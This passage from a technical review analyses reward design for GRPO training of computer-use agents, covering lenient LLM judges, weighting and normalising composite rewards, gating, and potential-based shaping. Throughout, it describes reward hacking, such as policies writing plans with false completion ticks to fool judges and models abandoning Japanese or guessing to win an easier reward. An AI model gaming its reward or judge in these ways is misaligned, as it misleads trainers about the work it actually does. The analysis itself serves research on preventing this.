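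The comparison is a little uneven, because one condition removes all the text and the other removes only some of the screenshots. The text also contains evidence, such as what the agent typed into a form several pages earlier, and judges were less accurate without it. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the list of actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, though 11.6% of verdicts changed. The text clearly matters a great deal, but we can only infer that it makes judges lenient. A more direct test would delete only the agent's closing claim of success and count how many more failures the judge caught.

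In LiteGUI, a ticked step in a plan is also a claim that the step is complete. If the judge accepts "[x] create a new folder" without checking that the folder exists, it makes the same mistake about a single step.

### Larger models, stricter prompts and separate stages

A judge's leniency depends partly on its instructions. In *CUARewardBench* (October 2025), Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team tested seven models as judges on 272 OSWorld attempts and 346 single steps, all labelled by people. For whole attempts, the judge had to decide only whether the agent had succeeded under the looser prompt, but also had to identify redundant steps, the first error and a better action under the stricter one. The table shows precision (%) for the four general-purpose models.

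| Judge (October 2025) | Attempts, looser prompt | Attempts, stricter prompt | Steps, looser prompt | Steps, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.8 | 63.1 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.9 | 80.0 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.0 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 76.8 | 82.9 | 64.0 | 69.5 |

A judge that accepted everything would have a precision of 51.1% on attempts and 52.6% on steps, so the 7B model was barely useful for grading steps. Going from 7B to 32B helped a lot, but going from 32B to 72B did not, possibly because the 32B model had received extra reinforcement learning.

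The stricter prompt mostly replaced one error with another. It turned Qwen2.5-VL-32B from a lenient judge into a strict one. The share of failed attempts the model accepted fell from 34.8% to 18.0%, while the share of successes it rejected rose from 19.4% to 30.9%.

The step results are closer to LiteGUI's setup because, under the looser step prompt, the judge saw the attempt only up to the step in question, just as LiteGUI's judge sees nothing after the plan. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted 58.5% of the bad steps. The team had picked bad steps that looked reasonable, so an ordinary sample would give a lower figure, but reasonable-looking mistakes are the ones a judge rewards during training.

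Combining judges can raise precision, but it can also leave some attempts without a verdict. When the team required three combinations of model and prompt to agree, precision on whole attempts reached 89.8%, but the published rates imply that about 35% of attempts got no verdict. The team had not tried the method in reinforcement learning.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) compared two existing judges on attempts by Qwen3-VL-Plus at 500 tasks. ZeroGUI's judge, which takes a vote, agreed with people on 76.60% of attempts. WebJudge, which lists the task's checkpoints, describes what changed between successive screenshots, and then decides whether the changes meet the checkpoints, agreed with people on 90.00%. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 66.48% for ZeroGUI's judge and 77.27% for WebJudge.

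These figures also show the direction of the errors, if F1 treats successes as the positive class. F1 equals 2T / (2T + E), where T is the number of successes correctly accepted and E is the total number of errors. The voting judge made 117 errors, so T must be 116. The staged judge made 50, so T must be 85. Both graded the same attempts, so there were at least 116 successes, and the staged judge rejected at least 31 of them. At most 19 of its errors were therefore accepted failures. It can have rejected no more than 50 successes, so there were at most 135 in total. The voting judge therefore missed at most 19 successes and accepted at least 98 failures. The staged judge was far better at catching failures, but it rejected more than a quarter of the successes.

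An earlier benchmark, *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, June 2025), gave models two candidate outputs for one step of a task and asked which was better. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score, 61.6%, and GPT-4o had the best planning score, 73.2%. A forced choice can't show whether a judge is too lenient, but it does test whether the judge puts outputs in the right order. This makes the benchmark more relevant to GRPO, whose advantages depend on that order.

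### Why the error rate changes during training

All of these figures come from fixed collections of outputs, but a policy's outputs change as it trains. A judge's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of bad work. It equals the sum of wₖfₖ, where fₖ is the probability that the judge accepts a bad output of kind k, and wₖ is that kind's share of all bad outputs, which changes during training.

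Suppose 90% of a policy's bad plans are obviously wrong and the judge accepts 4% of them. The other 10% contain convincing false ticks, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Overall, it accepts 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 12.6% of bad plans, the same rate as LiteGUI's. If training then increases the share of bad plans with false ticks to half, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 47%, even though the judge still accepts each kind of plan at the same rate as before. A calibration set could warn of this only if it included many examples of false ticks and they were analysed separately.

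Several results are consistent with this, though none tests a plan judge like LiteGUI's. *Checking the Checkers* cites a grader that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. The review notes that nobody had directly measured how far fixed tests understate the errors a policy can exploit during reinforcement learning. For image generators, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports that a frozen judge's scores matched an external panel's less closely as the policy moved further from its starting point. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and over five rounds the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

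*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot policies, notes that researchers rarely report both how often a judge agrees with people and how much the policy it trains improves. *VeriCUA* (2026) comes closer to this for computer-use agents by comparing every verdict from two training runs with a check of the actual outcome. A judge trained for the job agreed with those checks more often than a prompted version, by 4.2 points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second. LiteGUI has no comparable measurement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement study doesn't rule out reward hacking. People would have to grade plans the policy wrote late in training to show whether the 12.6% still held.

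## How the judge, task and format rewards are weighted and summed

A judge's mistake reaches the policy only through the *composite reward*, the single number that the trainer computes from the judge's score and the other rewards. The harm a wrong grade does therefore depends on that calculation. For each output, LiteGUI computes

R = 0.60 × action match + 0.30 × judge score + 0.10 × format and length.

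The action match is the task reward here, but it checks a single step against the human-verified actions and doesn't measure whether the agent would finish the task. It can also mark down a good action, because Wu and colleagues can't list every action that would work. Only about 11,000 of the 70,000 training screens have several verified actions, and the others presumably have just one. The format term rewards output in the required machine-readable JSON structure and deducts credit for excessive length.

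### A worse action can earn more

The matching function gives 10 points for the right type of action, 5 for the right position and 4 for the right text or keys, then divides the total by the points available, which are 15 for a click and 14 for a keyboard shortcut. A click near the centre of the target earns all 5 position points. Outside the target, the position points start at 2.5 and shrink exponentially with distance. If there are several verified actions, the policy's action gets the highest score it earns against any of them.

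In the folder example, either clicking the icon or pressing Ctrl+Shift+N is correct. The table shows the reward, before the format term is added, for four possible actions when the accompanying plan is weak (0.3) or perfect (1.0).

| Proposed action | Match | Reward, plan graded 0.3 | Reward, plan graded 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the centre of the icon | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Click just outside the icon | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
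| Press Alt+F4, which closes the window | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Click on the far side of the screen | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The correct click with a weak plan earns 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.69. The click on the far side of the screen with a perfect plan earns 0.60 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.70. The worse action therefore gets the higher reward, and closing the window also earns more than the correct click.

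This happens because a click gets two-thirds of the match for being the right type of action, wherever it lands. Among outputs that propose a click, the action term therefore varies only between 0.40 and 0.60, a range of 0.20. The judge's term has a wider range, from 0 to 0.30, even though the judge has half the weight of the task reward.

A distant click gets a higher total reward than a correct one whenever the judge scores its plan more than two-thirds of a point higher. For a near miss, a gap of one-third is enough, and six of the ten possible pairs of different judge scores are at least that far apart.

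These reversals do little harm if good plans usually come with good actions. If plans and actions are unrelated, the errors should largely average out over many groups, since correct clicks will come with good plans as often as wrong clicks do. They become dangerous if the policy regularly pairs an impressive plan with a poor click, because a judge that doesn't see the action can't discourage this.

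GRPO also removes the size of the gap between rewards, because it divides by their standard deviation. Suppose eight of the 16 outputs for a screen combine the correct click with the weak plan, and the other eight combine the distant click with the perfect plan. The rewards differ by only 0.01, but every correct click gets an advantage of −1 and every distant click gets +1.

### When only the judge's score varies

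Suppose four outputs propose the same correct action in valid JSON of acceptable length, and the judge grades their plans 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. With full credit for action and format, the rewards are 0.79, 0.85, 0.94 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.895 and their standard deviation about 0.081, so the advantages are −1.30, −0.56, +0.56 and +1.30.

Those are exactly the advantages that the judge's scores would produce on their own. If every output has the same action and format credit c, its reward is c + 0.30s, where s is its judge score. Subtracting the mean removes c. The difference that remains is 0.30 times the difference in judge scores, and the standard deviation is 0.30 times the standard deviation of those scores, so the 0.30 cancels:

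Multiplying s by 0.30 does not change A, because the factor also multiplies the standard deviation and cancels: A = 0.30(s − mean of s) / (0.30 × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s).

A weight of 0.03 or 3 would give the same result. (Trainers add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid division by zero, but its effect here is negligible.) Although the judge's stated weight is 30%, it has 100% of the realised influence on this group. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this distinction by calling the coefficients "weights, not fixed shares of realized reward".

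Groups like this may be common. Wu and colleagues sampled eight actions from their fully trained policy on each of 50 validation screens, and 255 of the 400 actions (63.75%) were valid. The policy found an average of 0.66 different valid actions per screen, or 33 in total, so at most 33 screens had any valid action. Those screens account for at most 264 samples, of which 255 were valid, so at most nine screens had a mix of valid and invalid actions. On at least 41 of the 50 screens, the eight actions were therefore all valid or all invalid.

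Rewards can vary even within a group whose actions are all valid, because a click near the edge of a button scores lower than one at its centre. Rewards for invalid actions can vary more. Still, on screens the policy has mastered, most of the remaining variation in reward probably comes from the judge. Before GRPO, only 229 actions were valid, again on at most 33 screens, so far more groups could have contained both valid and invalid actions. The judge's influence on the easier screens probably grew as the policy's actions improved.

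Dynamic sampling strengthens this effect. In its usual form, it replaces any group whose rewards are all equal, so without a judge, a screen on which all 16 outputs press the correct shortcut would drop out of training. If the judge gives those outputs different plan scores, the screen stays in and the judge alone determines the update.

The format term, by contrast, has too little effect. Malformed JSON already scores zero on action matching, which lowers the reward by far more than the 0.10 lost on format. For the 30B policy, Wu and colleagues also restricted generation so that every output had the required fields. The format term could then separate outputs only by length, so its 10% weight had no influence when all the lengths were acceptable.

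### Why the reward that varies most dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this result. Let GRPO add up several rewards, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward i within the group and σ that of the total. For a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage A is

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is simply σᵢ/σ. A reward with a standard deviation of 5, added to one with a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage, while the other has 0.20.

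The same calculation for LiteGUI multiplies each reward's standard deviation by its weight. In a group of nearly identical clicks, for example, the standard deviation might be 0.05 for the action match and 0.27 for the judge's score. Multiplied by their weights, these become 0.030 and 0.081. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and format is constant, the advantage has a correlation of 0.35 with the action match and 0.94 with the judge's score. A trainer can log these weighted standard deviations during training to see how much influence the judge really has.

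A reward that varies a lot is not necessarily informative. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO with 50 possible actions and three rewards, each a noisy measure of how good an action was. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or failed on the two less noisy rewards. By the same logic, a judge with erratic scores could outweigh an accurate task reward that varies less.

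They also trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more and dominated training under GRPO. The policy first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its answers was in English and received a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

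MO-GRPO normalises each reward within its group before adding them up. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale. With this change, the preference rate rose to 68.8%. However, plain MO-GRPO gives every reward equal influence, so if it were used on LiteGUI, output length would count as much as choosing the right action.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO's divisor rescales the whole group but leaves the relative weights of the rewards inside it unchanged. In the paper's worked example, one large reward accounts for about 91% of the quantity that sets the divisor, so that reward shrinks the contribution of every other reward in the group. The divisor therefore determines how groups compare with one another, while the order of outputs within a group depends only on the weighted sum.

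### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA, also normalise the rewards separately, but they reapply the trainer's weights afterwards. For reward k and output j, they compute

Aₖ,ⱼ = (rₖ,ⱼ − mean of reward k in the group) / (standard deviation of reward k in the group),

and then the weighted sum w₁A₁,ⱼ + w₂A₂,ⱼ + … over all the rewards. Finally, they normalise these sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as the trainer adds rewards.

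Liu and colleagues object that ordinary GRPO discards information. For example, when two outputs are scored on two pass-or-fail checks and one output fails both, the total rewards are 0 and 1 if the other output passes one check, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. GRPO gives the same advantages in each case, −0.71 and +0.71 with the sample standard deviation they use. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so it reinforces passing both checks twice as strongly as passing one.

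In tool-calling experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct calls and for correct format. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and correct format by 0.6 points.

The difference between GRPO and GDPO was larger on mathematics, where training rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.8% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO cut the overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%.

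Even so, changing the weights often had little effect on which reward the policy prioritised. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and it changed clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. They think this is because a policy pursues the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. Their solution was to give the length reward only when the answer was correct, which is a type of gate covered in the next section.

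GDPO also solves only part of the original problem. A reward that is constant within a group still contributes nothing to the advantage, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, and correlations between rewards still affect how much each one counts. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other because GDPO combines them into one advantage before updating the policy.

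### Subtracting the mean without dividing

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images, for up to 75 rounds of tool use. A separately served model, Qwen3.8-27B, compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The trainers then add or subtract 0.10 for particular behaviours, such as repeating a search.

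Each of the 16 attempts at a question gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward of the other 15, and this difference is not divided by anything. With only two attempts, for example, rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 would give advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and rewards 0.02 apart would give +0.02 and −0.02. Tai and colleagues chose this method because the judge's score for the same answer can vary slightly between calls, and they didn't want training to amplify this variation.

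The next table applies the three methods to LiteGUI's reward. The middle columns show the group with eight correct clicks and eight distant ones, and the last column shows the four outputs that differ only in their plans. The GDPO figures use LiteGUI's weights and omit the final batch step.

| Method | Correct click, plan 0.3 | Distant click, plan 1.0 | Actions tied, plans 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
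| GRPO | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.30, −0.56, +0.56, +1.30 |
| Long-MDR's advantage | −0.005 | +0.005 | −0.14, −0.06, +0.06, +0.14 |
| GDPO | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.39, −0.17, +0.17, +0.39 |

Long-MDR still gives the wrong click a higher advantage, but the difference is so small that the update has little effect. GDPO reverses the ranking because it widens the narrow range of the action match before applying the 0.60 weight. Both methods preserve the 0.30 in the last column, so a group where only the judge's score varies has less effect than under GRPO.

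When Liu and colleagues removed the division in the tool-calling task, accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO's, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell to 0%, from 4.7% before training. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. A likely explanation is that GRPO's division had been boosting the format reward in groups where correctness was tied, just as it boosts the reward from LiteGUI's judge when actions are tied. This boost is useful for an exact check of format but risky for a judge's opinion of a plan, which can be wrong.

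Subtracting the mean also doesn't stop a high-variance reward from dominating the sum. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation test, a mean-only version of GRPO raised the preference rate from 35.6% to 42.6%, still worse than the untrained model. Tai and colleagues' main experiments test other parts of their training recipe, so they don't show how much the choice of advantage helped.

### When separate normalisation weakened the correctness signal

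Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that normalising rewards separately made training worse for a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching. The agent's reward had five parts: the overlap between its answer and the correct one, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Verma called the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, also abbreviated GDPO, but it is a different design from the other GDPO.

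Verma ran four versions of the method, and none did as well as an earlier run that summed the rewards before normalising them. The plain version failed, and another was unstable. A third had learned nothing when it ran out of memory at about step 213, and the last had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma concludes that the method diluted the signal from correct answers.

Normalising rewards separately can leave correctness with limited influence on the advantage. With five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. Correlations between the rewards can lower this further. After normalisation, the covariance between reward k and the weighted sum is wₖ plus the sum of wⱼρⱼₖ over the other rewards, where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between rewards j and k. With equal weights, a correlation of −0.25 between correctness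 and each of the other four would reduce this covariance to zero. Some of Verma's rewards did conflict, since attempts that searched well also tended to incur larger search penalties.

This negative result is less clean than Verma claims, because one version crashed, another ran out of memory, and the later versions changed more than the normalisation. The runs are better evidence about one search agent than about NVIDIA's method.

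The settings also differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. Liu and colleagues combined two or three rewards and wanted the policy to satisfy most of them in full. Ichihara and colleagues wanted accuracy and readability to count equally, but readability dominated only because its scores varied more. Verma had one main reward and four minor ones. Verma's earlier reward already scaled the minor ones by the correctness of the answer, so it encoded much of the distinction that separate normalisation was meant to recover. Normalising rewards separately increases the influence of those that vary little, which helps when their small variation is an accident of scale but hurts when the designer kept them small on purpose.

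LiteGUI has features of both. It has only three rewards, with explicit weights to reapply, but its judge's score is supposed to be secondary and is sometimes wrong. Suppose again that half of 16 outputs click correctly and half click far away, but that the judge gives fifteen plans 0.8 and one plan, belonging to a distant click, 1.0. GRPO still ranks that click below the correct ones, with a reward of 0.70 against 0.84. Under GDPO, the lone 1.0 gets a normalised score of +3.87 because it is rare. Even after the 0.30 weight is applied, the distant click's advantage is +0.56, higher than the correct clicks' +0.52. Separate normalisation would therefore fix the reversal in the earlier example but introduce a new one here. Wu and colleagues' ablation only switches the plan score on or off, so it doesn't show which method or weight would suit LiteGUI best.

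## Making the judge's reward depend on task success

LiteGUI rewards a good plan even when the accompanying action is wrong. With a *gate*, the trainer gives one reward only if another condition holds, for example rewarding the plan only when the agent clicks the right icon. A gate can be useful even when the judge makes no mistakes. If a secondary reward is easier to earn than the main one, the agent may pursue it instead, even when both rewards are accurate.

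### When the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a small model of training. An output can earn a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, and a secondary reward, such as one for a short answer. Each is 0 or 1. Apart from an option that earns nothing, the policy has two approaches:

- The easy approach always earns the secondary reward, and also earns the primary one with probability η.
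- The hard approach earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

The *compatibility* η is the chance that one output earns both rewards. The *primary success rate* ρ is how often the hard approach earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

The trainer combines the two rewards with a function f(primary, secondary). Suppose f is symmetric, meaning that swapping the rewards never changes the total, as with a sum or average. Suppose also that f never falls when either reward rises, and that it is higher for one success than for none. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the easy approach to 1 from any starting policy. The proof uses the average update, so it ignores the sampling noise of real training.

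Both approaches earn the double reward equally often. The rest of the time, the easy approach is certain to earn one reward, while the hard approach sometimes earns none. The easy approach's expected reward is therefore higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)].

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the easy approach averages a total reward of 1.10 and the hard one 1.01, a difference of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. But the agent earns the primary reward only 10% of the time with the easy approach, compared with 91% with the hard one.

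Li and colleagues traced the average updates for this case, starting from a policy that chose the hard approach 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. GRPO favoured the hard approach at first, but after about 10,000 updates the policy chose the easy one 99% of the time. The true reward, which they defined as 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the secondary, rose and then fell towards 0.19, although the hard approach would have earned 0.83. This rise and fall resembles the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues measured, but here neither reward contains any errors.

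The takeover can be so slow that a short training run might end long before the problem appears. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took about a million updates from one starting policy.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

LiteGUI weights action matching twice as heavily as the judge, so its reward is not symmetric and the theorem doesn't cover it. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the hard approach has the higher expected reward whenever the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. The division changes that threshold. The table shows the largest ratio at which training settled on the hard approach in Li and colleagues' calculations, which assumed no output could earn both rewards.

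| ρ | No division | GRPO, policy starts mostly hard | GRPO, policy starts mostly easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

LiteGUI's ratio of 0.5 would be safe at ρ = 0.7 but not at 0.3, though these thresholds are only a rough guide because its rewards are graded rather than all-or-nothing. The threshold of zero means that even a ratio of 0.001 failed. When no output in a group earns the primary reward, GRPO's division cancels the secondary reward's weight. Such groups are common on hard tasks. Training sets usually mix easy and hard tasks, so a weight that is safe for some tasks can fail on others.

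Li and colleagues also varied the weights in real training. They rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for correct answers to mathematics problems and added a deliberately flawed secondary reward for negative answers. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Accuracy collapsed later when the secondary weight was smaller, but every run with a weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when they rewarded correctness alone.

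For the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse into negative answers, but it failed when the secondary reward was for brevity.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

In their solution, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), Li and colleagues first choose an *anchor*, the reward that an output must earn before any other reward counts. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure each copy's KL divergence per token from the starting model on text that the copy generates. The anchor is the reward whose copy diverges least.

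The method is based on the idea that a reward with a shortcut pushes the policy towards outputs the starting model almost never produced, such as a nine-token answer to a hard problem. It therefore favours the reward that moves the policy less. In tests, the secondary rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method always selected correctness.

Choosing the reward that moves the policy least as the anchor might work badly for LiteGUI. The policy has already learned to write plans in the style of the judge's own model, so training on the plan score alone might barely move it, and that score could become the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true goal. A trainer who already knows that the task reward should come first can skip this selection step.

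TAG then pays

anchor × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for the secondary reward. The table compares this rule, with λ = 1, with two simpler ones.

| What the output earns | Plain average | Pay only for both | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secondary only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Primary only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the same small model of training, Li and colleagues prove that TAG reverses the earlier result. GRPO settles on the hard approach from any starting policy if the primary reward is the anchor, η is below 1 and ρ is above zero.

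Tests of the rules used Qwen3-4B and a secondary reward for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) | Share of answers correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
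| Pay only for both | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

With the plain average, the policy learned to give a bare guess. With TAG, it kept most of its accuracy and gave answers 44% shorter than after correctness-only training, but its pass@4 fell by about 5 points.

Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short failed as badly as averaging the two rewards, even though it never rewards a short wrong answer. This is probably because a bare guess was right about a fifth of the time and then earned the full reward, while a long correct solution earned nothing. Multiplying the judge's score by task success is a version of the same rule. An output that succeeds at the task has to keep its task reward even when it doesn't earn the secondary one.

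On Qwen3-1.7B, TAG also raised the share of short wrong answers to 39% of outputs, from about 7% after correctness-only training, even though these answers earned no reward. The policy seems to have learned to be brief in general. An agent trained with a gated judge might similarly learn to write impressive plans for tasks it then fails.

### Would a gate work for a judge's score?

Li and colleagues' secondary rewards were for brevity, short running time and negative answers. None came from a judge, so applying their results to a plan score is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for outputs that fail the task, since the gate withholds the plan reward from them however the judge grades the plan. But when all 16 outputs in a group succeed, all are eligible for the plan reward, and the judge's grades determine the whole GRPO update. The judge's mistakes then affect how the policy writes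 plans on screens it already handles.

LiteGUI would also need a threshold, because even a distant click earns partial credit for the action. If the trainer gave the plan reward only for clicks that land on the target, the reward for a distant click with a perfect plan would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 before the format term, below the 0.69 for a correct click with a weak plan.

The drawback is that the action check also makes errors. On a screen with only one verified action, a policy that chose a different valid action would lose the plan reward as well as part of the action match. A gate therefore increases the penalty for valid actions missing from the verified list.

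### Two more tests of gates

In their work on GDPO, Liu and colleagues use a *conditioned reward*, a secondary reward which they set to zero unless the primary reward reaches a threshold. For mathematics, they gave the length reward only when the answer was correct, so a wrong answer scored 0, a correct long one 1 and a correct short one 2. These are twice TAG's rewards with λ = 1, and GRPO's division cancels the factor of two. Their GRPO runs therefore test the same rule with a different model and a milder length limit of 4,000 tokens.

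The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over limit | AMC accuracy | AMC answers over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 57.2 |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3 | 29.2 | 82.9 | 8.6 |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 0.3 |
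| GDPO, gate | 57.7 | 12.3 | 85.9 | 3.8 |

With GRPO, the gate improved accuracy on AIME but lowered it by about one point on three of the other four benchmarks. With GDPO, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on AIME and helped or made little difference on the others. These effects are much smaller than those Li and colleagues found, probably because 4,000 tokens leave enough room to reason, so the ungated runs never ended up guessing without reasoning. The gate also made the effects of the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, which it had not done without the gate.

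Like LiteGUI, Verma's search agent acts over several steps. An early version added rewards for good search behaviour even when the answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on output length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

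Verma then changed the reward to

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four terms),

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and σ is the sigmoid function. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. A better argument for it is that nearly correct answers still earn some credit for good behaviour.

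In a later comparison, training without the gate didn't collapse, but its results were worse than with the gate and declined. The size of the gate's benefit is uncertain because two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that prompted the gate.

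### What a gate costs

The policy can learn from a gated reward only if it sometimes succeeds. If a trainer rewarded plans only when the agent completed the whole task, every attempt at a task the agent always fails would receive zero reward, because the gate discards the intermediate grades that let GRPO learn from failures. Li and colleagues' guarantee for TAG has the same limit, since it requires ρ to be above zero.

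Gating on a single action has a smaller drawback, but in Wu and colleagues' test, the fully trained LiteGUI policy produced no valid action in eight samples on at least 17 of the 50 screens. On screens like these, a gate that required a valid action would remove the judge's score and leave only partial credit for the action.

An ungated judge is also most dangerous on these hard screens, because a low ρ allows the easier reward to dominate. The trainer has to choose between a gated judge that gives a weak signal and an ungated one that may reward the wrong behaviour.

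Verma suggests a compromise that gates rewards according to their purpose. Rewards for valid format and penalties for unsafe or repeated actions always apply. If these penalties applied only after success, an agent that was going to fail anyway could repeat a useless action without penalty. Rewards for progress apply only when a checker confirms a real change, such as a form field that now contains the correct value. Rewards for efficiency apply only after confirmed progress or success. The gate can also start soft and become strict once the agent sometimes succeeds. The search-agent runs did not test this design advice.

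### Paying for changes in a progress score

*Potential-based shaping* keeps a signal on failed attempts by paying for changes in a score, not for the score itself. Let Φ(s), the *potential*, be a score for how close state s is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the trainer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

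Suppose γ is 0.9 and a language model scores the desktop 0.2 without the Reports folder and 0.8 with it. Creating the folder earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. Deleting it next earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.62, or −0.56 after discounting, so an agent that repeatedly creates and deletes the folder gains nothing. If the trainer used the score directly as the reward, the agent would receive another 0.8 each time it recreated the folder.

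Over an attempt of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent can't change the first term, and the second goes to zero if the attempt continues indefinitely or if the trainer sets the potential of every final state to zero. The same policies are then best under both the shaped reward and the task reward, however wrong the scores are.

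Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping doesn't change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies this result to scores from a language model. In its three-state example, the best policy stayed the same even with misleading potentials up to 20 times the size of the task reward.

The guarantee requires the potential to be bounded and to depend only on the state, which can include the current subgoal. A state must also have the same potential when the agent enters it and when it leaves. Hounwanou and colleagues' formula breaks this condition when the subgoal changes. It adds a score for s′ against the old subgoal, but at the next step it subtracts a score for s′ against the new one. If the finished subgoal scores 1 and the new one 0, the agent keeps almost a full point for the switch. Scoring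 s′ against the new subgoal would fix this.

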